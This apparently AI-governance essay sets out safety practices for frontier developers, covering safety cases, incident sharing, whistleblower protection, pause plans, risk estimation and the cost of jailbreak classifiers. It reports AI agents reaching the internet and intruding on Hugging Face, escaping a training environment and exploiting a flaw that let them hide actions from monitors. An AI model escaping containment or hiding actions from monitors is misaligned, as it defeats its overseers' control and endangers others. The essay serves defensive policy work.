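Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 supports them. The company first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic investigated only after release, when METR asked for details. It found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. A training decision had weakened evidence that the company later relied on.

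Aerospace is an imperfect guide, though, because engineers understand how an engine fails far better than anyone understands how training shapes an AI system. The argument that an AI system is safe will therefore have to rely more on tests. A company can still open the file before a training run starts. The research lead would record which choices could make later tests harder to trust, what the model is expected to be able to do at each stage, and which results would stop the run. METR has also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions in advance, because a wrong one shows that the company understands its model less well than it thought.

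OpenAI came close to making a safety case for a training run in August 2026. It delayed its largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller models to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security quoted it. OpenAI later said it started the run on 28 August. For a full safety case, it would also need to explain why results from the smaller models should hold for the larger one, and let someone outside the project challenge that reasoning.

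### Reporting incidents beyond the company

The best evidence that developers should warn each other is that Anthropic found its three intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff saw agents under test reaching the internet in late May. If OpenAI had told other developers then, Anthropic could have started looking nearly two months earlier.

Under the state laws, incident reports go to government, so warning competitors remains voluntary. Other industries have standing arrangements for sharing such warnings. American airlines pool safety data with the Federal Aviation Administration, and nuclear operators exchange accounts of equipment failures through an industry body. Both share near misses as well as accidents. AI companies would need to do the same, because what staff observed in May was still a near miss at the time.

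A useful first notice could fit on two pages. The head of security would describe what the model did, which safeguard failed and how another company could check for the same fault. The company could withhold details that would help an attacker until it has fixed the fault. OpenAI has handled ordinary software flaws this way. After its agents found a dangerous bug in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, OpenAI told the project's maintainers, who released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

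By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An adviser could ask how long after each event OpenAI sent the notice. Lawyers will worry that an early account may turn out to be wrong and that a plaintiff may quote it. A company can partly address these concerns by marking the first notice as preliminary and giving a date for the full version.

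Companies may soon have fewer legal duties here. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a December 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Wiblin, a critic of the bill who was working from a leaked text, says it would bar states from requiring AI companies to report incidents, publish safety plans or obtain independent evaluations. If Congress passed a similar bill, an agreement among the companies to notify one another would matter more.

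### Sign-off and audit outside the product team

OpenAI and Anthropic already have people who review safety before a release. The proposed practice is stricter because the person who signs off must have no stake in the launch date, and the board must hear promptly if the chief executive overrules a refusal to sign off.

Anthropic's staff survey shows why it matters whether the people asking the questions have a stake in the result. Five of the 16 respondents first gave answers that implied a more capable model. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant, but did not follow up in the same way with the 11 whose answers implied less risk. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it warned that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. Someone outside the team that needed the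 result could have questioned all 16 with perhaps a day's work.

Whoever signs also needs some protection from dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the board's safety committee alone could dismiss the person who signs, colleagues would have less reason to suspect retaliation.

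An internal auditor samples past launches, alerts and access requests, checks whether staff followed the company's rules, and reports directly to the board rather than through the chief executive. The auditor should not also sign off launches, because they would then be checking their own decisions.

METR's March review found the kind of gaps an auditor would look for. An automated scan for training environments that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4 percent of environments, which Anthropic's staff had given a basic check by hand. Monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, covered 10 percent of use, and METR recommended raising that to nearly 100 percent. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most internal use of its agents, though the July incidents may have influenced that decision more than METR's recommendation did.

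Auditors also have to confirm fixes. In October METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported. An internal auditor could keep each item open until someone had retried the attack and failed. Illinois will require an outside audit from January 2028, so a company that starts its own audits in 2027 can find its failings before an outside auditor does.

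### Staff who raise concerns

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 with nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares he had already earned). To be sure of keeping it, he had to sign a non-disparagement agreement promising never to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

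Since then, California has required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to directors. Contracts have changed less. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had just left Google DeepMind, published a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it "forbids any criticism forever". He said he had raised the clause through a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed. Within two weeks of his post, Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and announced that new contracts no longer extended it past employment. Existing contracts did not change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

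British law already voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, for instance about a crime or a danger to health and safety. One employee thought the clause was probably unenforceable but expected it to frighten colleagues anyway. Google could therefore be asked to write to everyone who signed it, including those who have left, and release them from it, which would be simple and inexpensive. The internal channel also needs a deadline, such as a written answer within 30 days, so that a complaint like Kirsch's can't simply lapse.

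Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Balesni denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

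Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings at OpenAI as evidence of the risks of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers for a living, and OpenAI did not publicly identify the information at issue, so we can't conclude much about the company's motives from the case. But it exposes a gap that any developer working with outside evaluators could close. The general counsel can publish which outside organisations safety staff may talk to, which subjects they may discuss without asking, and who will answer doubtful questions within a day. Someone outside management would review the facts before anyone is dismissed over such a conversation.

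Outside reviewers can then use the channel as a source. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about its risk report. Anthropic replied that its policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. Such an answer is informative only if staff trust the channel.

### A plan for stopping

A pause plan consists mostly of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a stated warning sign appears. OpenAI paused work several times in 2026 and had to settle some of its rules during those pauses. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company was rewriting its safety rulebook, which it admitted was out of date.

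The August pause had two causes: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that the Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company can write down a capability threshold in advance. Events like the attack are harder to foresee, but a trigger such as "a model reaches a system outside its test" would have covered both the attack and what staff saw in May.

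The plan also has to specify which work continues during a halt. A total halt in August would have stopped the work on smaller models that OpenAI needed to judge whether to go on. If customers already use the model, the plan should name an older one to replace it, since a product lead will resist switching off a service without a replacement.

In August, OpenAI's restart conditions were vague. It wanted more evidence of alignment and decided for itself how much was enough. The conditions were more concrete for the September pause, which followed the escape from a training environment. OpenAI tightened its defences and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. A company could require the same steps before any restart, set a minimum length for the break-out exercise, and have an outsider confirm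 the result.

These pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI resumed training after each of its own. They are fair evidence that a leading company can withstand a brief stop after something has gone wrong. It is still unknown whether one would stop for six months because of a test result while competitors carried on. Government may not be able to force a company to stop. Under the draft bill that Wiblin describes, the Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a single federal court that a risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. A yearly drill would at least show whether the people on call can stop a large run, and how long it takes them.

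### Sharing safety methods

Developers can learn from how others fix problems, as well as from their accidents. After METR asked about Opus 4, Anthropic described in its public documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had dealt with training pressure on written reasoning. The following year, OpenAI disclosed a related fault in its own training. A company that reads such an account knows what to look for, though there is no sign that Anthropic's disclosure led to OpenAI's.

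Some methods are riskier to share. A technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable, and a detailed description of a monitor helps anyone who wants to evade it. Cybersecurity firms publish general practices and share the details only with smaller, trusted groups. AI companies could do the same. Lawyers will want to review these exchanges for antitrust problems, especially if the companies discuss release dates.

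Customers need this material too. A robot maker that uses an AI coding agent has to argue that its own product is safe, and would need the developer's safety argument for the agent as part of its own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an invented company of this kind, drawing on Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming. It finds that developers do not currently supply such cases for customers to build on. A developer's sales team might support a request to supply them, since large industrial buyers may come to expect them.

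### Whether disclosure turns into paperwork

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that exist to confirm a decision somebody has already taken. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could become paper safety. Barrett and colleagues add a newer concern, that a company under time pressure, with AI systems drafting the text, can produce a coherent safety case that none of its decision makers understands.

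METR's reviews are the best reply so far, because they led Anthropic to change what it had written. An earlier version of the October 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed issues from the earlier version. In March 2026, METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its report. One of the two significant issues was Anthropic's assumption that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training might also produce them.

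The May review found a clear error. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 staff in its survey thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In March, METR had accepted that all five doubtful respondents changed their answers when asked again. In May, after Anthropic had shared details of the follow-up, METR reported that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR found the error because it had access to the underlying records, so a request for outside review should list the records as well as the report.

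These are changes to documents, and it is harder to show that a review has changed a safeguard or a launch. Barrett and colleagues propose testing the decision maker. Whoever approves a launch would write a short statement of what they understand, show that they can explain the safety argument and predict what would follow if parts of it failed, and list what they don't understand. The method has not been tried on real executives. A company could start smaller by listing which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they came out differently, as METR asked Anthropic to do in 2025. The chief executive could sign that list before the test results arrive.

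## Estimating how much risk a practice removes

A company that receives a dozen safety requests at once will probably start with the cheapest, so an adviser needs some idea of which ones would remove the most risk. A rough estimate takes three steps:

1. Name a path to harm, meaning a specific chain of events that ends in catastrophe. For example, a criminal group steals a model's weights and uses the model to shut down a power grid.
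2. Estimate S, the share of the total catastrophic risk from AI that runs through that path at that company.
3. Estimate F, the fraction of that share that the practice would block if it were in force.

A practice removes S × F of the total risk, where S is the share of that risk the practice addresses at one company and F is the fraction of that share it would block. If 2 percent of all the risk runs through theft of weights at one company, and upload limits would block 30 percent of that, the limits remove 0.6 percent of the total. To compare practices within one company, the adviser can measure S against that company's risk alone, since this changes every result by the same factor and does not affect their ranking. F assumes the practice is already working, so the chance that the company adopts it is a separate estimate.

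### Breaking a path into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, show how to put numbers on a path. They work at SaferAI, a group that studies how to manage AI risk. They multiply the number of people who might attempt an attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage if all of them do:

risk of the path = attackers × attempts × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × damage

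A practice usually changes only one or two of these terms. Suppose p₃ is the chance that a thief who has reached the weights gets them out of the building's network, and an upload limit lowers it to q₃. The other terms cancel, so F = 1 − q₃/p₃. In an invented example, if the limit lowers this chance from 50 percent to 10 percent, F is 80 percent. If a quarter of the theft risk in that example comes from people who would carry the files out on a drive, which the limit doesn't prevent, F drops to 60 percent.

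So an adviser can estimate F without knowing how many thieves there are or how much damage they would do. S depends on both, and on the size of every other path, so it is much less certain. Two practices that act on the same path have the same S, so the adviser can rank them on F alone.

The estimates should be ranges. If S is between 1 and 4 percent and F is between 30 and 70 percent, the effect could be between 0.3 and 2.8 percent of the total, a ninefold spread. Murray and colleagues collect a most likely value and a confidence interval for each term, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of values. This gives a narrower range than multiplying the extremes, because the guesses are unlikely all to be too high at once. Someone with only an afternoon can still multiply the extremes and treat two practices as tied if their ranges mostly overlap.

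### Where the numbers come from

Incident records are most useful for harms that happen often. Murray and colleagues cite a cyberattack analysis that used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to find the steps where AI saves attackers the most effort. We can learn little from such records about rarer harms. After ten years without a given kind of catastrophe, its yearly chance could still be as high as about 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

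Near misses and smaller incidents help more because they show the steps that can lead to harm. An adviser can go through each step of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and ask where each candidate practice would have stopped it. A single incident shows that harm can happen in a particular way, but not how much of the total risk comes from harm happening that way. People also tend to overrate whatever would have prevented the last accident.

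Tests are a better source for F. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies track how well their controls work, such as the success rate of containment, as well as how dangerous a model is. For the upload limit, security staff could try to smuggle out a dummy file of the right size 20 times with the limit off and 20 times with it on. If they succeeded ten times with it off and twice with it on, F would be 80 percent, as in the example.

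A test result holds only for the conditions of the test. In ExploitGym, OpenAI saw attacks on infrastructure fall more than a hundredfold after restoring a model's ordinary instructions. That would be an F above 99 percent, but only for those attacks in one set of tasks. An adviser who applied the figure to all internal use would be claiming far more than OpenAI measured.

Tests can also help estimate S. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who had language models as well as the internet, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The difference could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the result means that novices using the models of summer 2025 accounted for little risk, so filters on biology questions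 would have removed little risk from that group. It is weaker evidence about today's models or people who already have laboratory training.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise the risk of catastrophe proportionally. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine repeating the trial and finding that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, a little over double.

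Older industries mainly supply methods for estimating risk. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers draw trees of events that lead to an accident and put a probability on each branch. They can do this to a demanding standard, such as the American aviation regulator's limit, cited by Campos and colleagues, of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Those probabilities rest on long records of how parts fail. Past records are a weaker guide to thieves, who change their behaviour to get round inspections, as some AI models might. Borrowed numbers are probably safest for practices that act on ordinary staff, such as second-person approval in a bank.

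Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. Murray and colleagues use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise. The closest thing to a published F for AI safeguards is in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

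The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 percent with safeguards in place. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove 68 percent of the total risk, or 89 percent of the risk added by AI. A report that quotes F, the fraction of risk removed, from this study should specify which risk it means.

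No single company could claim either figure. The forecasters assumed that developers had to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against users who try to trick them into answering. They also assumed that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The study gives the combined effect of these measures, and AI companies don't control the DNA screening.

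Two studies give some evidence of how accurate such judgements are. Before Active Site had its results, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them. The forecasters overestimated how much language models would help beginners at the bench. Their median forecast for the group with models was 27 percent, five times the true figure. Virologists said 40 percent and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, said 16. In the earlier study, forecasters underestimated how soon models would pass a written test. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The groups in the trial forecast were small, so specialists may not always be worse, but an adviser should ask at least one good generalist as well.

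### What two surveys of practices measured

Experts have also rated safety practices directly. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023), which Stein-Perlman recommended in his 2023 reading list, reports a survey about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 51 responded, about half of whom worked at AI companies. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what such companies should do, on a scale from −2 to 2.

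On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with each statement and under 5 percent disagreed. Seven practices had 98 percent support: risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, red teaming, restrictions on use, monitoring of use, and internal review before research is published.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked about effect more directly. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 completed it. They rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; harmful bias; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They could instead mark a measure as not technically feasible. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together,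 and almost two-thirds included outside audits before release.

| | Schuett and colleagues, 2023 (average agreement, −2 to 2) | Uuk and colleagues, 2024 (share agreeing that it works, lowest to highest across the four risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Risk assessment before release, 1.9; tests for dangerous capabilities, 1.9; outside model audits, 1.8 | Incident reports and sharing of security information, 70–91%; risk assessment before release, 70–86%; outside audits before release, 62–87% |
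| Bottom | Notifying other companies before a release, 0.4; avoiding jumps in capability, 0.6; letting other companies examine a model before release, 0.7 | Identity checks on customers, unlearning (removing a harmful ability from a trained model) and sharing safety cases all scored relatively low |

The three lowest-ranked measures in the 2024 survey were also the ones respondents most often marked as infeasible, though only 9, 8 and 7 percent did. The result for safety cases may be unreliable because Uuk and colleagues print the same description for "sharing safety cases" as for "transparent governance structures". If respondents saw that description, they were not rating safety cases.

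Neither survey ranks practices by the risk they remove. Someone who thinks a practice removes a thousandth of the risk and someone who thinks it removes a tenth can both strongly agree that companies should do it. When almost every answer is near the top of the scale, an adviser can learn very little from the difference between 1.9 and 1.8 among 51 people. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, since a respondent could endorse "third-party model audits" without deciding how long the auditors get or what they may see. Respondents also never had to give up one practice to get another. Uuk and colleagues' list of ten is the closest to such a choice, but it also leaves out cost.

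Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The answers therefore overstate what a voluntary practice would achieve. The researchers warn readers not to treat agreement that a measure works as support for adopting it.

The choice of respondents affects the results too. Schuett and colleagues say that their invitations probably favoured people they knew, and they looked mainly for specialists in AGI safety and governance. In the 2024 survey, people from industry made up 17 percent of those approached but only 8 percent (six people) of those who answered. Experts who finish a long questionnaire about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it. In 2023, though, company staff agreed with the statements more than academics and civil society did, so having few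 of them does not necessarily raise the scores. The larger problem may be that the respondents have similar expertise. If most of them study how to test models before release, they will know the case for testing better than the case for other practices, and few will have run a data centre's security.

The answers are also dated. In 2023, the statement that companies should treat internal use of a model like an external release scored 1.0, well below average. The July 2026 attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had not released, so the statement might score differently now.

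A larger survey has come out since, but it asked about risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They first assumed business as usual, then a world where companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average estimate fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6 to 7 percent for harm from competition between developers.

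These figures can't be turned directly into S. They describe the whole world rather than one company. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The panelists were risk specialists, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

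The survey is more useful as a check on F. The experts thought that all pragmatic efforts together would remove about 44 percent of the risk from dangerous capabilities. An adviser who claims that one practice removes most of a risk this broad is far more optimistic than the panel was about all the efforts combined, though one practice may block most of a narrow path. Saeri and colleagues didn't define the efforts or ask which ones would work, and they suggest a further study to do so.

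### Finding hazards without ranking them

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) doubt that this kind of calculation suits the danger of losing control of AI inside a company. There is no established way to split that danger into steps, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are immature. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control, though they have applied it mostly to cyberattacks.

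Carlucci and colleagues instead used systems-safety analysis, which looks for accidents that happen even though no single part has failed. They used public documents to model a typical developer that uses an AI coding agent on its own software, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review and restricted access. They then applied three methods.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis starts from losses the company can't accept and works back to the states that could lead to them. The analyst diagrams who controls what and what information each controller gets, then asks how each command could go wrong. In one example, the safety team correctly orders an agent shut down, but only after the harm has happened, because the approval procedure was slow or the warning sat in a queue. OpenAI's missed warning of May 2026 was a similar failure.

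The Functional Resonance Analysis Method examines how ordinary work gradually weakens controls. For example, a company may install a new model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one, or a reviewer may read the agent's explanation before the code and then see what the explanation led them to expect. The researchers used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis to check published safety frameworks for missing pieces. They found that the frameworks named no one to hold several responsibilities, including the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, although someone did have the authority to expand one.

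The researchers then declined to rank the hazards. Estimating likelihood and severity requires operating data that companies don't publish, and the researchers thought numbers drawn from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They left the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident histories, the volume of monitoring and how much code each reviewer handles.

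They are right that public documents can't support precise figures. But a company with enough engineers for only three of twelve repairs will rank them anyway, perhaps by following whoever argues most forcefully. A range with written reasons at least gives colleagues something to correct. An adviser can use systems analysis to find the paths, then attach ranges and ask the company for the data that would narrow them most. Carlucci and colleagues suggest some, including the time from alert to intervention and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. An employee could collect these in a few days.

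Two analysts using these methods can draw different diagrams of the same company. The second method, functional resonance, also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would miss a model that deliberately evades its monitors.

### How estimates go wrong

The easiest mistake is to add up the effects of overlapping practices. Suppose one monitor catches 50 percent of an agent's unauthorised actions by reading its reasoning, and another catches 40 percent by checking its commands. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70 percent, rather than 90. If both send alerts to the same overworked person, the second may add almost nothing. Carlucci and colleagues expect this kind of dependence, because pressure for speed tends to loosen access rules, review and alert settings at the same time. The adviser should therefore estimate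 F against the controls the company already has, and estimate it again after each new practice is in place.

Paths to harm need the same care because they can overlap. If an adviser lists "theft by a foreign state" and "bioweapon made with a stolen model" separately, some of the risk will be counted twice, and every practice that protects model weights will seem to remove more risk than it does.

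Another mistake is to ignore that some of the harm a practice blocks at one developer will happen through another developer's model. If d is the fraction of blocked harm that moves to other developers, the practice removes S × F × (1 − d) of the total risk. With S at 2 percent, F at 60 percent and d at 50 percent, that is 0.6 percent instead of 1.2 percent.

The size of d depends on the path. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, so d is high for misuse whenever a similarly capable model has weaker safeguards. Thieves can also switch targets if a rival's weights are about as valuable and easier to steal. But when a company stops its own test agents from escaping, that risk doesn't move to a competitor, so d is close to zero. This favours isolation and internal monitoring over filters on customer requests, at least when only one company is likely to act.

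Other companies can also increase a practice's effect by copying it or learning from it, as Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. An adviser who expects imitation should record its effect as a separate estimate, because that estimate is easy to inflate and can make almost any practice look worthwhile.

Practices also change how people behave, and false reassurance can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose staff who try out each new model by hand catch 20 percent of the dangerous ones, and the company adds an automated test that catches 40 percent of those the staff miss. Of every 100 dangerous models, 80 used to get through and now 48 do, so F is 40 percent. If managers then drop the manual check because the test looks rigorous, and the test catches 40 percent on its own, 60 get through and F falls to 25 percent. If they also release stronger models because they trust the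 test, the practice could add risk. Before settling on F, the adviser should ask the people who run the existing checks which ones they would drop once the new one was in place.

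## Judging whether a company would adopt a practice, and ranking the list

A practice removes no risk at a company that refuses it, and companies refuse mainly because of what they would have to give up. People in the field call this the "safety cost" or "safety tax". It takes at least seven forms, rather than the single rate that "tax" suggests, and each form affects different people.

| Cost | How to measure it | Who feels it most |
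|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Percent added to the cost of running a model, or share of the company's total | Research leads |
| Staff time | Engineer-months to build it, then hours a week to run it | The team that takes it on |
| Delay | Days before staff or customers get a new model | Product leads |
| Lost usefulness | Harmless requests refused; tasks the model can no longer do | Customers and sales staff |
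| Legal exposure | Promises a regulator could enforce; documents a plaintiff could quote | Lawyers |
| Lost secrecy | What reviewers or rivals learn about unreleased work | Research leads and security staff |
| Disruption | Number of people in other teams who must change how they work | Everyone except the team that proposed it |

An outside review of a risk report needs almost no computing power, but it takes the company some time and requires it to share some confidential information, so an adviser should expect a lawyer or a product lead to object. Monitoring internal agents doesn't require sharing confidential information, but it uses a good deal of computing power, so the adviser should expect an objection from whoever runs the computing clusters.

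Disruption is the easiest drawback to miss, because it doesn't appear in the budget of the team that proposes the practice. Suppose a company requires a second person to approve every request to read a model's weights. The software is cheap, but if researchers make 300 requests a week and wait half an hour each time (invented figures), they spend 150 hours a week waiting, nearly four people's full-time work. Most of them will find something else to do in that time, so the company probably loses fewer hours of work, but researchers will still complain about the full wait.

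Some practices have benefits that partly offset the resources they take. A monitor that catches a coding agent deleting the wrong files helps engineers as well as the safety team. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argues that many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted it to accept the safety tax, the extra resources that safety takes, and that this gives the company more talent to put into safety. Karnofsky worked at Anthropic by then and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, its president and a co-founder. He says that people shouldn't take his word on trust.

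### How a cost can fall

The best-documented example is a set of filters that Anthropic built to stop people using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These filters, called classifiers, are AI models that check users' questions and the main model's answers, and block anything that looks dangerous. They mainly target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

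The prototype refused far too many requests and used far too much computing power. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic conceded in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that such a system might not be practical to deploy. The researchers then rebuilt the filters from a smaller model, gave them a much longer list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds for blocking. The new version added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

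By January 2026, the added compute had fallen to about 1 percent and the refusal rate to about 0.05 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That is about 500 refusals per million requests, down from 3,800.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the researchers reduced the compute their system needed. Attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked innocent to a filter that couldn't see the question, so the researchers first had a single classifier read the question and answer together. This worked better but used 50 percent more compute. They then put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, which passed on only about 10 percent of traffic. False alarms at this first stage were acceptable because flagged exchanges were checked again instead of refused.

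Finally, they replaced the classifier that used less compute with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. Anthropic researchers had earlier tried a related idea, a filter that reused the main model's computation and added only one layer of work (a large model has dozens of layers).

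| Design | Computing used (earlier system = 100) | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier first, then the full one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then the full classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 1 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which belongs to its larger line of models. Any filter adds proportionally less compute to a larger model, so the table gives a fairer comparison than the headline figures. In the table, the first design still uses nearly 29 times as much compute as the last.

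The redesign also accounts for less of the fall in refusals than the headline suggests, since the earlier system in the table already refused only 0.073 percent of requests. The 0.38 figure is rough because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, a difference that chance could explain. It also describes a filter for chemical weapons only. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the full list of weapons, the resulting filter refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

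All these numbers come from Anthropic. The savings don't seem to have weakened the protection, since people paid to attack the systems found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the last design than in any other.

A company's judgment about whether a practice's overhead is acceptable may not hold a year later. A company that calls the overhead acceptable may only mean that it has no more efficient method yet. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues presented overhead of 23.7 percent as compatible with practical deployment. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that the same overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

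Someone also has to fund the work that makes a practice cheap. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, and testing its final design took an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Other companies can copy the design without repeating all of that work, but each would have to train its own probe, because a probe reads the internal numbers of one model. Karnofsky compares this kind of work to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal.

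Better engineering mostly reduces computing, staff time and wrongly refused user requests. It won't ease a lawyer's worry about a public promise or keep an outside reviewer from learning about an unreleased model. Narrowing the proposal or negotiating its terms reduces those problems.

### How much cost a company will accept

A company may not adopt even an easy practice if hardly anyone there cares about the danger. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes four levels of how much a company might be willing to do to protect against AI that acts against its developer's intentions. Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them.

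- **Safety case.** The developer is willing to do what it takes to keep the risk very low. Shlegeris's working definition is a chance below 1 percent that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and below 5 percent if the model tries fairly hard to defeat the safeguards.
- **Rushed but reasonable.** The developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be careful.
- **Rushed and unreasonable.** It makes little effort, and does badly what it does attempt.
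- **Existential war.** It would as soon lose control to an AI as lose to its enemy, so it accepts far greater risks.

He thinks competition will probably keep companies from meeting the first standard. Most of his post is about a version of the third standard, in which ten employees are seriously worried and the rest of the company pays lip service. Like many startups, the company lets people work without much supervision, so the ten can build a good deal themselves. The company keeps them on because firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone.

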